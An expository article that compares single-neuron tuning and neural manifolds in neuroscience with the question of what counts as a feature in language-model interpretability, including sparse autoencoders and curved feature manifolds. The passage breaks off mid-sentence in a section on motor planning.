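# Neural manifolds and single-neuron tuning: what the neuroscience debate implies for features in artificial networks

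## Tuned neurons, population states and network features

Single-neuron tuning and neural manifolds are two ways of describing how a network of neurons carries information. Tuning describes what each neuron responds to. A manifold describes the shape formed by the network's activity patterns, where each pattern is the activity of many neurons at one moment. Neuroscientists have long argued over which description identifies the working parts of the brain. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside artificial neural networks such as language models, now have a similar argument about "features", their term for the units of content that a network represents. They disagree over whether a feature is a neuron, a direction in the space of the network's activity, or a curve or surface in that space.

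### Tuned cells and the neuron doctrine

The tuning tradition owes much to experiments on the visual cortex of cats. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) used tungsten electrodes to record from several hundred cells in lightly anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light onto the retina. They studied 45 of the cells closely, for two to nine hours each. One cell fired strongly in response to a narrow vertical slit of light in the middle of its receptive field, the patch of retina from which light could influence its firing. A horizontal slit through the same point had no effect, nor did a large disc of light that covered the whole field.

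Hubel and Wiesel could explain the cell's preference for upright slits from a map of its receptive field. Light excited the cell in an upright strip and inhibited it in the areas on either side. An upright slit fell only on the strip, so its excitatory effects added up. A horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancelled. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its response rose quickly to a maximum. A graph of the cell's average response against the slit's angle is its tuning curve.

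The practice of finding the stimulus that drives a cell best, and taking that stimulus as the cell's function, spread well beyond vision. The British vision scientist Horace Barlow turned it into a general theory in *Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972), which set out five "dogmas" that he called speculative: (1) interactions between cells are the right level at which to understand the nervous system; (2) the sensory system represents a stimulus as fully as it can with as few active neurons as possible; (3) experience and development fit each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that sets it off, to patterns that recur in the input; (4) perception is the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a great many, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names; and (5) the faster such a neuron fires, the more certain the presence of its trigger feature.

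Barlow put the first dogma more strongly in the body of the paper, where he wrote that a description of what one nerve cell passes on to others, and of how it responds to them, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* takes this wording from a book by the vision theorist David Marr. Marr rejected the claim but kept the idea behind it that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells are doing. The same issue comes up whenever someone proposes a unit larger than the cell, because other cells have to pick up whatever a population carries.

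If each neuron has one function, as the doctrine holds, experimenters should find that a population divides into specialized groups. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes evidence against this from outside the early sensory areas. Cells in motor cortex tracked both high-level properties of a movement, such as its path and speed, and low-level ones, such as muscle force. The correlations between a cell's activity and the movement also drifted over time.

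### The population as the unit

The arm area of motor cortex supplied the best-known early alternative. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others spaced around it in three dimensions. Of the 282 cells they studied, 224 fitted a simple rule:

d(M) = b + k cos θ

Here d(M) is the cell's firing rate during a movement M, b is a constant for that cell, k measures how strongly direction changes its firing, and θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, the one for which it fires most. Such a cell changes its rate with movements in almost any direction. The experimenters found no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions. A single cell's rate is not enough to identify the direction of a movement, because the rate depends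 only on θ and is therefore the same for every movement on a cone around the preferred direction.

To recover the direction, Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each cell an arrow along its preferred direction. They set the arrow's length to the cell's change in firing from its constant b, and reversed the arrow if the firing fell below b. The sum of all 224 arrows, which they called the population vector, pointed very nearly where the arm went, and the true direction generally lay within a 95 per cent confidence cone around it. The method worked because the preferred directions covered three-dimensional space, so the sideways errors of different cells largely cancelled. In related experiments with movements in a plane, they recomputed the vector every 20 milliseconds and found that it predicted the movement well before the arm started to move.

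The paper opens by stating that for many functions the relevant unit is the population rather than the individual neuron. The evidence for this is good but limited. The direction was ambiguous in each cell's activity but could be read from the sum across cells. However, that sum uses every cell's preferred direction, so it depends on the cells' tuning curves. The analysis also assumed that each cell contributes along its preferred direction. The experiment did not show that the spinal cord, or anything else downstream, computes this sum.

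By the late 2010s experimenters could record far more cells at once, and a finding about motor cortex grew into a general programme. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, brought together work on fluctuations shared between cells, decoding, dynamics and artificial networks, and saw a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, codified the doctrine for research on attention, memory and decisions. They grant that the idea is old, since Donald Hebb argued in 1949 that assemblies of cells were the basic unit, but they consider the connected set of concepts and methods new. They also hold that studying populations need not displace the study of single neurons.

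An example from Ebitz and Hayden shows what the population view can add. In the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, the pattern of activity across neurons indicates which object an animal is looking at, while the overall size of the response predicts how well the animal will later remember it. That size is in effect a sum over all recorded neurons, whether or not they are tuned to the object. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that a researcher working cell by cell would have thought to pool them. The sum could be calculated from single-cell recordings, so the population view helps here by suggesting a new question.

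### State spaces, manifolds and two kinds of dimension

The basic concept of the population doctrine is the state space, which has one axis for each neuron's firing rate. The activity of three neurons at one moment is a point in a three-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as their activity changes. The space for a hundred neurons has a hundred axes and can't be drawn, but distances, angles and directions are defined in the same way.

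Neurons influence one another and share inputs, so many combinations of firing rates rarely or never occur. Neuroscientists call the region of state space that activity does occupy a neural manifold. *Neural manifolds*, an essay in The Transmitter defending the idea, sets three conditions: activity stays on a surface, the surface is smooth and continuous, and its intrinsic dimension is smaller than the number of neurons.

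The essay explains that last condition with a bowl. Suppose that the activity of three neurons always lies somewhere on the surface of a bowl. The bowl's linear dimension is three, because it is curved and describing it with straight axes takes all three. Its intrinsic dimension is two, because two numbers are enough to locate a point on it, for example how far the point is from the bottom and in which direction. The distinction comes from Jazayeri and Ostojic's 2021 paper, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, which uses a ring as its simplest case. One angle locates any point on a ring, but describing the ring with straight axes takes two if it is flat and may take three or many more if it is warped.

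The 224 motor cortex cells from the 1986 study fit the same scheme. If they all followed the cosine rule exactly, their joint activity across all reach directions would form a stretched sphere in a space with one axis per cell. The sphere's linear dimension would be three, and its intrinsic dimension would be two because it takes two angles to specify a direction in space.

Researchers usually estimate linear dimension by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight axes along which the data vary most. They then count the axes needed to reach a set share of the variance, commonly 80 per cent, so the result depends on the threshold. Noise also complicates the estimate, and most methods seem to overestimate both linear and intrinsic dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which latent variables the population carries, and the linear dimension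 reflects how the circuit processes them. Activity that spreads over many axes is easier to separate by a weighted sum of firing rates, the simplest computation a downstream cell could perform. But if it spreads over arbitrarily many axes, what an animal learns in one situation transfers poorly to another.

A coding dimension is intermediate between the single neuron and the curved surface. Ebitz and Hayden use the term for a straight direction in state space along which activity changes with a task variable. Several such directions span a flat subspace. Neurons with no visible tuning can contribute to a coding dimension. Some variables that researchers once thought lay along a straight line, such as the evidence for a decision, may follow a curve. Ebitz and Hayden leave the reason for this open. The curve might help other areas read out the variable, track how hard the decision is, or merely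 result from limits on how fast neurons can fire.

Neuroscientists use the word "manifold" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Chung and Abbott (2021) point out in *Neural population geometry* that noisy and sparsely sampled recordings often yield clouds of points that are not manifolds in the mathematical sense, and that neuroscientists also apply the word to flat subspaces. A paper with "manifold" in its title may therefore report a curved ring or the first few axes of a PCA.

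### Neurons, directions and manifolds in artificial networks

The language models that interpretability researchers mostly study are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one token at a time and contain the network's neurons. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how much of that neuron's output vector the block adds to the stream.

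Chung and Abbott define a state space for both biological neurons and artificial units, with one axis per neuron or unit. Interpretability researchers call the same thing activation space. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes are privileged, meaning that rotating them would change what the network computes. The residual stream has no such function of its own, so an engineer could rotate its axes, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get essentially the same outputs. A single coordinate of the residual stream is therefore a poor candidate for a unit of meaning.

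The researchers who set the field's vocabulary, before 2025, began much as Hubel and Wiesel had, by collecting the inputs that most strongly activated a neuron and looking for what they had in common. Some neurons responded to inputs that clearly shared a feature, but others were polysemantic, responding to inputs with no apparent connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Directions were the obvious alternative to neurons as the units that might correspond to single concepts, since work on word vectors in the 2010s had already shown that adding and subtracting vectors could capture relations between words. Researchers could also construct a direction for a chosen concept. For example, they averaged the activations for several true statements, subtracted the average for similar false ones, and added the difference back into the network to steer its output. Goodfire, an interpretability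 company, favours curved features, but its *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the linear approach as surprisingly powerful.

Directions alone do not explain why neurons should be polysemantic. The superposition hypothesis, which took its present form in 2022, offers the explanation that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another. If one of the three features is active with intensity 1, measuring the activation along each direction gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes the error completely. If two features are active together at intensity 1, each measures 0.5, half its true intensity. Superposition therefore causes little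 error as long as few features are active at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions if these only need to be almost at right angles. Since there are more features than neurons, many features must share a neuron, which will then look polysemantic even if each feature has a single meaning.

If that is right, the task is to find the directions. From 2023 onwards the main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second, smaller network that receives an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum

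x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

in which the d's are directions from a learned dictionary, usually much larger than the number of dimensions of x, and the f's say how strongly each is present. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing x accurately and for keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers, or another language model, then label each direction by looking at the text that activates it. The resemblance to Barlow is close. His second and fourth dogmas call for a large stock of units of roughly word-like complexity, only a few of them active at any moment. An SAE looks for a code of that kind, with directions in place of cells.

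An SAE will produce a list of directions whether or not the network's own features are straight. Features for the months of the year are unlikely to be straight, because a single direction would put January and December at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. A circle puts every month next to the right ones, and Goodfire lists circular loops for months and for days of the week among the structures that several groups have found in language models. Two directions are enough to define the plane containing the circle, but knowing those directions does not tell us that the activity stays on the circle or that its position there gives the month.

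Goodfire complains that SAEs "shatter" such shapes. Its example is a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "door", from perfect rhymes at one end to poor ones like "wire" at the other. The SAE needed 23 directions to reproduce the curve. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", tokens beginning with "Mor", the word "Corporate" in titles, and the boundaries between XML tags, but none mentions rhyme. The example shows that a list of directions can be accurate without showing what they have in common. It is only one example, though, chosen by researchers developing a rival method, and some of the fault may lie with the labelling. Goodfire also says that one can rebuild manifolds from SAE features.

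Findings like these have led many researchers since 2024 to propose feature manifolds as units in their own right. In late 2026, however, researchers returned to individual neurons and found many of them easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested.

### How the units correspond

Each field thus has the same three candidates.

| Candidate unit | In the brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
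| Neuron | A cell with its tuning curve | An MLP neuron; the residual stream has no close equivalent |
| Straight direction or flat subspace | A coding dimension; the axes found by PCA | A linear feature; a steering vector; one entry in an SAE's dictionary |
| Curved manifold | A ring of population states for the angle of an edge | A feature manifold, such as the circle of months |

The neuroscience debate between tuned neurons and neural manifolds does not correspond to the interpretability debate between linear features and feature manifolds. A linear feature is a pattern across many neurons, so when neuroscientists contrast single neurons with populations, it falls on the population side, as feature manifolds do. Interpretability researchers who contrast linear features with manifolds have usually already stopped treating single neurons as the unit of analysis.

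Each neuroscience finding supports only a limited conclusion about artificial networks. Broad tuning and mixed selectivity are reasons to look beyond single neurons, but they support linear features, such as SAE directions, as much as curved ones, such as circles. A low linear dimension in a motor cortex recording shows that activity stays near a flat subspace, which is not evidence of curvature. Evidence that a variable follows a curved path through state space is relevant to the choice between linear features and feature manifolds, while evidence that single cells do particular jobs is relevant to using MLP neurons as units of analysis.

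The candidates also overlap. Ebitz and Hayden note that the response of one neuron counts as a subspace of the population, so a neuron is a direction that lies along an axis. A straight line, in turn, is a manifold without curvature. Neurons and manifolds are also linked through tuning. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* explains that the tuning curves of single cells together determine the shape of the ring on which a population represents the angle of an edge. The Transmitter's essay calls the choice between the neuron and the manifold a false dichotomy. Its author accepts the neuron as a fundamental computational unit of the brain, but holds that the processes guiding behaviour exist only at the population level. Others disagree about what would make one level more real than another, and this dispute is now often framed as one between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian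 views of the brain.

A set of tuning curves, a few straight axes and a curved surface can all accurately describe the same recording, so showing that one of them fits is not enough. For a brain area or a layer of a language model, researchers also need to show which of these the rest of the system depends on, so that they can predict the response to a new input and the effect of changing the activity directly.

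## How tuning curves and manifolds determine each other

A single equation connects a population's tuning curves to its manifold. Let x be a latent variable, such as the angle of an edge or an animal's own sense of which way it is facing, and let y be the list of firing rates of N neurons. Then

y = F(x)

where F assigns a list of N rates to each value of x. The first entry in the list, plotted against x, is the tuning curve of the first neuron, the second entry is the tuning curve of the second, and so on. The whole list for one value of x is a point in state space, and as x runs through its values the point traces out the manifold. Picture a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each value of x. The rows are the tuning curves and the columns are the points of the manifold, so anyone who has all the rows also has all the columns.

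De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, start from this equation plus a noise term. They allow x to be almost anything the population jointly tracks, including internal quantities such as attention or a plan to move. If x consists of D numbers, at most D coordinates are needed to locate a noise-free state, and D is the intrinsic dimension.

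The equation is limited because tuning curves describe average responses. An experimenter could measure the curves one cell at a time, on different days, and assemble the manifold of average states from them. That manifold would omit the moment-to-moment fluctuations that cells share, which only simultaneous recordings can capture.

### Three neurons and a circle

For example, three neurons might respond to an angle θ, each firing at a rate of 1 + cos(θ − φ), where φ is the neuron's preferred angle. The three preferred angles are 0, 120 and 240 degrees. This is the cosine rule from the 1986 motor cortex study, with b and k both equal to 1 and movements confined to a plane.

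At θ = 0 the three rates are (2, 0.5, 0.5), and at 60 degrees they are (1.5, 1.5, 0). Both sets add up to 3, as do the rates at every other angle, because three cosines spaced 120 degrees apart add up to zero. All the states therefore lie in the plane of points whose coordinates add up to 3.

They also lie at a fixed distance from the point (1, 1, 1). The squared differences from that point are 1, 0.25 and 0.25 at θ = 0°, and 0.25, 0.25 and 1 at θ = 60°. Their sum is 1.5 at every angle, so the manifold is a circle of radius √1.5, or about 1.22. Like any flat ring, it has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of two.

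As in motor cortex, one neuron's rate leaves the angle ambiguous. The first neuron fires at 1.5 for both 60 and 300 degrees. But each position on the circle corresponds to a single angle, and the distance between two states depends only on the difference between their angles. States whose angles differ by 60 degrees are 1.22 apart, and states with opposite angles are 2.45 apart.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that the joint activity of two neurons with cosine-like tuning traces a circle if their preferred angles are a quarter of a cycle apart, and an ellipse that grows steadily thinner as the gap widens beyond that. Some pairs of tuning curves produce a loop that crosses itself. At the crossing, two angles produce the same activity, so they can't be distinguished from those two neurons alone. Adding a third neuron that responds differently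 to the two angles removes the crossing.

### How narrow tuning bends the ring

The circle in the example is flat because the tuning curves are broad. Raising each rate to the fourth power and dividing by eight keeps the peak at 2 but makes each curve roughly half as wide.

| Angle θ | Rates with broad tuning | Sum | Rates with narrow tuning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 2, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.02 |
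| 30° | 1.87, 1, 0.13 | 3 | 1.52, 0.13, 0 | 1.64 |
| 60° | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 | 0.63, 0.63, 0 | 1.27 |
| 120° | 0.5, 2, 0.5 | 3 | 0.01, 2, 0.01 | 2.02 |

The sum of the rates is no longer constant. The states for the three preferred angles, 0, 120 and 240 degrees, define a plane in which the rates sum to 2.02. In the states halfway between them, the rates sum to only 1.27, so those states lie off that plane and no single plane contains the whole ring. The ring extends along each neuron's axis in turn and bends back towards the origin in between.

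With three neurons, the ring spans at most three linear dimensions, but with more neurons it can bend into more. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the extreme case, in which each neuron responds only to its own stimulus. As the stimulus changes, the state moves to each neuron's axis in turn, so the ring has as many linear dimensions as there are neurons, even though its intrinsic dimension is still one.

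Narrowing the curves also changes which stimuli have states that are far apart. With narrow tuning, two edges that differ by 30 degrees may activate entirely separate sets of neurons, and their states are then as far apart as if the edges differed by 90 degrees. Kriegeskorte and Wei call this a "splitter" code. Broad tuning gives a "lumper" code, in which neighbouring angles have similar states and the distance between states keeps growing with the difference in angle.

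### Why the linear dimension grows

De and Chaudhuri proved a theorem about this bending. They put neural activity in a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment. Their linear dimension is the smallest number of straight axes that can reproduce this matrix with a squared error below 5 per cent of its total squared size. This is the usual PCA count of axes for 95 per cent of the variance, except that they do not subtract the average activity first, which can change the count by one.

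The reason that broad cosine tuning stays flat lies in a standard identity:

1 + cos(θ − φ) = 1 + cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ

For each neuron, cos φ and sin φ are fixed numbers. Every state of the population is therefore a constant vector, plus cos θ times a second fixed vector, plus sin θ times a third. The last two vectors span the plane of the circle, however many neurons the population has.

Fourier analysis breaks any curve on a cycle into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per cycle. A narrow bump contains many of these waves, not just one. Each frequency contributes a cosine and a sine, each with its own fixed vector, so every additional frequency in the tuning curve adds two axes, as long as there are enough neurons.

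De and Chaudhuri make the argument exact by way of the covariance matrix, which holds the average product of the rates of each pair of neurons. Suppose that all the neurons have tuning curves of the same shape, with preferred values spread evenly round the cycle. The covariance of two neurons then depends only on the gap between their preferred values, and each row of the matrix is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of a single row. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal axis. For Gaussian, or bell-shaped, tuning curves of width σ, where the full cycle has length 1, the eigenvalue for the wave that repeats p times is proportional to

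exp(−4π²σ²p²)

This is also a bell curve, and it gets wider as σ gets smaller. The linear dimension, taken as the number of eigenvalues needed to reach 95 per cent of their total, is about 0.44/σ. This gives about 6 for a tuning width of 27 degrees out of 360 (σ = 0.075) and about 18 for a width of 9 degrees. A different variance threshold changes the constant 0.44 but not the 1/σ growth.

The result holds even if the tuning curves are not perfectly bell-shaped, and it holds approximately when preferred values are scattered at random or when the variable does not wrap round, as with time. More generally, if a neuron's covariance with the others is nonzero for only K of the N possible gaps, at least N/K eigenvalues are nonzero. For example, if each of 1,000 neurons covaries with 50, counting itself, at least 20 axes carry some variance, whatever the shape of the tuning curves.

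With several variables the growth becomes exponential. The eigenvalues now belong to combinations of waves, one frequency for each variable, so the number of combinations multiplies with every variable added. High-frequency combinations have small eigenvalues, but there are so many of them that together they hold most of the variance. De and Chaudhuri picture the combinations as points on a grid in D dimensions. The variance concentrates in a shell whose radius grows as √D/σ, and the linear dimension is roughly the number of grid points inside that shell, which is proportional to

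(K/σ)ᴰ / √(πD)

with K here a constant. For eight variables and broad Gaussian tuning, 95 per cent of the variance takes more than 600,000 axes. That is what one would get from a little over five axes per variable, multiplied together eight times.

A population's linear dimension grows similarly when each neuron's rate is a product of factors, one for each variable, as when attention scales a cell's response to a stimulus. It grows as the product of the factors' linear dimensions, even if every neuron is active much of the time. With Gaussian tuning, exponential growth breaks down only when the curves are so wide that every neuron responds substantially to every value of the variable. Cosine-tuned cells in motor cortex also have very wide curves, though not Gaussian ones, which explains why 224 of them could have a linear dimension of only three.

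### What this means for principal component analysis

PCA correctly counts the straight axes needed to hold a given share of the variance, but that count can differ from the number of variables the population carries. If a recording takes 18 axes to reach 95 per cent of the variance, the population might carry 18 independent variables, each along its own axis, or it might carry one angle through tuning curves 9 degrees wide. Collecting more data does not remove the discrepancy, and noise increases it. A small recording can hide it, because the linear dimension can't exceed the number of neurons recorded, but the measured dimension then rises as experimenters add neurons and conditions.

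In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another, on tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. The network's states should be two-dimensional, described by the time within the trial and the angle of the response, and they did form a surface like a bent cone. A linear method estimated seven dimensions, while a method that works on small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat, estimated 2.35.

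A high linear dimension does not always come from a simple curved surface. Fadanni and colleagues also reanalysed the responses of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse to 2,800 natural images. PCA needed about 1,200 axes to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The local method put the intrinsic dimension near 200 and detected no significant curvature, which suggests that the population carries many variables.

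The curvature test is weak in this setting, though. It checks whether the centre of a group of points is far from all of them, compared with the usual distance between neighbours. If 2,800 points were scattered over a sphere in a 200-dimensional space, each would be about as far from its nearest neighbour as from the centre, so the test would classify the sphere as flat. The dimension estimate has a related problem. It relies on neighbourhoods small enough to be flat, and 2,800 images may be too few to provide any in a space with so many dimensions.

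De and Chaudhuri suggest two reasons why PCA has still worked well in many studies. Laboratory tasks are simple and may keep activity within a few dimensions whatever the neural code. Brain areas may also differ, with narrow tuning and strong curvature in sensory areas and the hippocampus, and flatter activity in areas such as motor cortex, where the population's own dynamics may dominate. Tuning varies even within the hippocampus, where place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Some have fields that cover less than 1 per cent of a large environment, while others have broad fields for which PCA might not be far wrong.

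PCA can still serve as a first step. The lecture notes *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) recommend using it to find a small flat space that still contains the manifold, then applying a nonlinear method within it. For a strongly curved manifold, a space that preserves nearly all the variance may be far larger than necessary. De and Chaudhuri cite theorems showing that a manifold of intrinsic dimension D generally fits into 2D + 1 dimensions without crossing itself. By that standard, 17 axes would be enough to keep the states of the eight-variable population distinct, although they would capture little of its variance.

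### The same distances from different neurons

So far the argument has run from tuning to geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that it does not run all the way back. By the geometry of a code they mean the distances between the population's states for every pair of stimuli:

d(θ₁, θ₂) = ‖F(θ₁) − F(θ₂)‖

Tuning curves determine all these distances, but different tuning curves can produce the same distances. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole set of states changes how neurons fire but leaves every distance the same.

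The three-neuron circle makes this concrete. Its plane lies at a slant to all three axes. Rotate it until it is level with the first two, then add 1.22 to the first two rates so that none falls below zero. The new population has the rates

1.22 + 1.22 cos θ,  1.22 + 1.22 sin θ,  1.73

The states for 0 and 60 degrees are still 1.22 apart, and those for opposite angles are still 2.45 apart, but the tuning of individual neurons has changed. Originally, all three neurons had tuning curves of the same shape, with preferred angles 120 degrees apart. Now two neurons have preferred angles 90 degrees apart, and the third fires at the same rate whatever the angle. A researcher examining the second population one cell at a time would exclude the third neuron as untuned.

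For populations with narrow tuning, the change can be greater. After a rotation, each neuron's tuning curve is a weighted sum of all the old ones, so single bumps generally turn into irregular curves with several peaks. Bordelon, Pehlevan and Serre (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, applied a rotation to recordings of about 20,000 neurons from the visual cortex of a mouse watching striped patterns at different angles. They trained a simulated downstream neuron to compute a function of the angle from a weighted sum of the firing rates. After any given number of examples, it made the same errors with the rotated code as with the original.

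A short proof shows that this must happen. Write r(θ) for the list of rates and Q for the rotation, so that the new rates are Q r(θ). The similarity between two states, measured by their inner product, is then

(Q r(θ))·(Q r(θ′)) = r(θ)ᵀ QᵀQ r(θ′) = r(θ)·r(θ′)

since QᵀQ is the identity matrix for any rotation. What the downstream neuron computes after training depends on the population only through these similarities. The two codes therefore give the same performance on every task that such a neuron could learn.

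Something like this rotation may happen in brains. In many areas, the tuning of individual cells drifts over days and weeks while behaviour stays the same. Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, simulated a linear network that learns to preserve the similarities between its inputs. Any rotation of a good solution is equally good, so when they added noise to the learning, the connections kept changing. The cloud of states rotated rigidly, and the similarities between states stayed stable.

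Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) report a comparable pattern in recordings in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. They followed more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that ran round a figure-of-eight maze over 47 days. The correlation between the population's activity at the same place in two sessions fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for those furthest apart. Yet the relations between the patterns for different places survived, as they would if the code had been rotated or reflected. This does not show that the brain can use every rotation, because simply exchanging tuning curves between cells would also preserve those relations.

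### What a downstream reader can recover

Tuning curves and a description of the noise are enough to calculate how well any reader could decode the activity, including one that receives input from only some of the neurons. The description of the noise is essential because two states can be far apart and still easy to confuse if fluctuations shared across neurons move activity along the line between them. Kriegeskorte and Wei therefore measure distances after transforming the space so that the noise is equally strong in every direction, though such a transformation is not always possible.

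Such distances are enough to predict a reader's performance without knowing any tuning curve, provided that the reader has access to the whole population and can weight the inputs freely. This holds for the best possible reader and for simpler ones that compute a weighted sum. If the code rotates, the reader recovers exactly what it did before once it adjusts its weights.

Part of that performance depends on how fast the state moves along the manifold as the stimulus changes. The square of this speed is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how well small stimulus differences can be detected. On the three-neuron circle, it is 1.5 at every angle if θ is in radians and the noise is independent with a variance of 1. For a single variable, doubling the width of bell-shaped tuning curves halves the Fisher information. But Fisher information is local, so it does not capture the manifold's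 overall shape. Folding a manifold back on itself leaves the Fisher information unchanged but puts the states of very different stimuli close together, where noise can mix them up.

The distances do not show whether the information is concentrated in a few neurons or spread across the population. This makes no difference to a reader connected to every neuron, but it can be decisive for one connected to only a few. For example, a cell that received input only from the third neuron would get some information about the angle in the original three-neuron population but none in the rotated one.

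Kriegeskorte and Wei give other reasons why a brain might favour some tuning curves over others with the same geometry. Firing rates cannot fall below zero or rise above a maximum, spikes use energy, and some tuning curves may be easier for a circuit to produce. Bordelon and colleagues found that the mouse's code used less total activity than random rotations of it, a first sign that the axes of individual neurons may be special.

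The shape of a manifold alone determines even less about the tuning curves than the distances between known stimuli do, because the same shape is compatible with many assignments of stimuli to positions. For example, if the tuning curves are compressed around common angles and stretched around rare ones in a coordinated way, the three-neuron states still form the same circle, but the common angles take up more of its circumference.

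However, a recording also identifies which axis belongs to which neuron, in addition to giving the manifold's shape. Each neuron's tuning curve is the projection of the manifold onto that neuron's axis, so a researcher who can assign a coordinate to every position on the manifold can plot each neuron's rate against it. The researcher loses the tuning curves only by keeping the distances between points on the manifold and discarding the axes. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* describes reconstructing tuning curves from the internal structure of population activity, without measuring the variable that the cells encode. A ring does not determine the coordinate's zero point, direction or spacing, and the researcher needs outside evidence to identify the coordinate with something in the world.

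### Two descriptions of one function

If y = F(x) holds for a population, its neurons are tuned to x and its states lie on a manifold with x as coordinate. In a table of responses with a row for each neuron and a column for each value of x, each row is a tuning curve and each column is a point on the manifold. Finding one structure, such as a clean ring in state space, is therefore no evidence against the other. Someone who holds that only one of them is real must be making a further claim, such as that the circuit's mechanism depends on that one.

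Experiments can use rotation to test that further claim. If a system would work equally well after its states were rotated and the connections into and out of the population were adjusted to match, then the particular tuning of its units is one arbitrary choice among many, and the geometry contains everything that matters to the system. If the system would work worse, the tuning curves contain something that the geometry leaves out. Qin and colleagues' models include both cases. Their linear network works equally well after rotation. When they required firing rates to be zero or above, this was no longer true, and the only remaining symmetry they report is swapping neurons. The neurons then developed localised tuning curves, each with a single bump.

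A similar distinction applies to artificial networks, since an engineer can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the network's output but cannot do the same with the neurons of an MLP. The equation applies to both, and also to the directions found by an SAE, some of which respond to positions along a feature manifold much as tuned neurons do. De and Chaudhuri's result therefore implies that a long list of directions, each active over a short stretch of a curve, may come from a single variable, so the length of the list does not show how many variables the network represents.

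## What recordings from brains show

The equation y = F(x) does not specify which variables x a brain area tracks, how many there are, or what shape their manifold has. Researchers have to determine these from recordings, and the answers differ a good deal between brain areas.

### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues coined the term "mixed selectivity" for a pattern they found in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. The cells' responses are very diverse and often depend on nonlinear combinations of task variables, and this kind of selectivity is associated with a high-dimensional representation (as restated in Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014, *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*).

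A small example shows why the nonlinearity matters. Suppose a task has two variables, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and that one neuron fires at rate a and another at rate b. The four conditions then sit at the corners of a square. A downstream cell that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold can sort the corners into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways. It can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, so it can't respond only when exactly one variable is 1. Adding a third neuron that fires at a + b doesn't help, because the four corners still lie in a plane. If the third neuron instead fires only when both variables are 1, it moves one corner out of the plane. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third then gives 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise, and all 16 groupings become possible. As *Distributed processing of color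 and form in the visual cortex* explains, the number of such groupings grows exponentially with the dimension.

It is unclear how common this kind of mixing is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats nonlinear mixing as the normal case and linear mixing as marginal, but *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compares. The amount measured probably depends on the task and the statistical test. The origin of the mixing is also unclear. Cells that receive fixed random inputs would show some mixed selectivity by chance, but Lindsay and colleagues found that models of such cells only partly explain the recordings.

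The prefrontal result is a good reason to look at populations, but it concerns a limited set of separate conditions. It shows how many axes keep those conditions apart, but not whether the activity lies along a curve. The comparison with polysemantic neurons in language models is also loose. Under the superposition hypothesis, a neuron's mixture of meanings is a side effect of storing many features in few dimensions, whereas in the example above the mixture makes the new groupings possible.

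### Planning a movement without making it

In motor cortex, the same neurons are active while a monkey plans a reach and while it performs the reach. The areas involved send signals to the spinal cord, yet the arm stays still during planning. Traditional explanations held that planning activity stays below some threshold or that the spinal cord blocks it.

Matthew Kaufman and colleagues proposed a geometrical answer in 2014. Let r be the list of firing rates and m the activity of the muscles, and suppose that the muscles respond to weighted sums of the rates:

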